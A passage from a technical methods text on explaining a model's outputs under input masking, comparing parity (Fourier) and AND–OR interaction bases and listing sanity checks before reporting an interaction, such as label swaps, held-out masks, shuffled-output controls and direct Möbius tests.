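| Total size, with parities recoded as 0 and 1 | 1 | 1.5 | AND |

When parities take their usual values of ±1, minimising the total size of the coefficients replaces a single two-input AND with three parity terms. Recoding the parities as 0 and 1 makes the same rule keep the AND, even though the model hasn't changed. A researcher who uses a joint dictionary therefore has to report how its terms are scaled and whether the rule counts the constant's coefficient.

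The AND–OR papers leave parities out, so they do not show whether adding them would shorten the lists for trained models. The saving is probably small if most interactions have low order. ANDs and ORs can already express the exclusive or of two parts in two terms, and that of three parts in five:

$$2\,\text{OR}(m_1,m_2,m_3) + 2m_1m_2m_3 - m_1 - m_2 - m_3.$$

### Checks before reporting an interaction

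The first check is to swap the labels "kept" and "masked" and repeat the analysis. Fourier coefficients should keep their sizes and change sign only at odd orders, so any other change points to an error in the code or an unstable fit. In an AND–OR analysis, each AND should become an OR over the same set with the opposite sign, and vice versa. The total size of the coefficients, excluding the constant, stays the same, so if the list changes in any other way, there was a tie or the optimiser stopped early. A list of ANDs alone may change even when nothing is wrong, and the researcher should then say which conclusions hold only for one coding.

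To compare bases at equal numbers of terms, as proposed earlier, a researcher should measure the error on masks that were not used to fit the terms. Even at equal length, a larger dictionary has an advantage because it offers more lists to choose from. With ten parts, ANDs and ORs together give about a million times as many possible 20-term lists as ANDs alone. As a control, the researcher can shuffle the outputs among the masks. If the method still finds an almost equally short list, the shortness comes from the dictionary and not from the model.

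The unused masks should also keep different proportions of the input. Suppose that a model adds the effect of one word to an equally large AND of five others, and that an explanation fitted to uniform masks omits the AND:

| Share of words kept in the test | R² of the explanation |
|---|---|
| 25% | 0.99 |
| 50% | 0.89 |
| 90% | −0.67 |

The omission looks harmless when most words are masked, but makes the explanation worse than a constant near the intact input.

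In the first example, masks that keep few words reveal the missing five-way parity. The error is 1/32 on every mask. R² is 0.97 on uniform masks but about 0 on masks that keep 25% of the words, because the AND is then almost never active and the outputs hardly vary. If other words also affected the output, the variance they add could hide the problem again, so the researcher should also test the reported AND directly. Running the model on all 32 combinations of the five words, with every other word masked, gives the Möbius coefficient. Repeating the runs with the other words present shows whether the interaction also exists in the original sentence.
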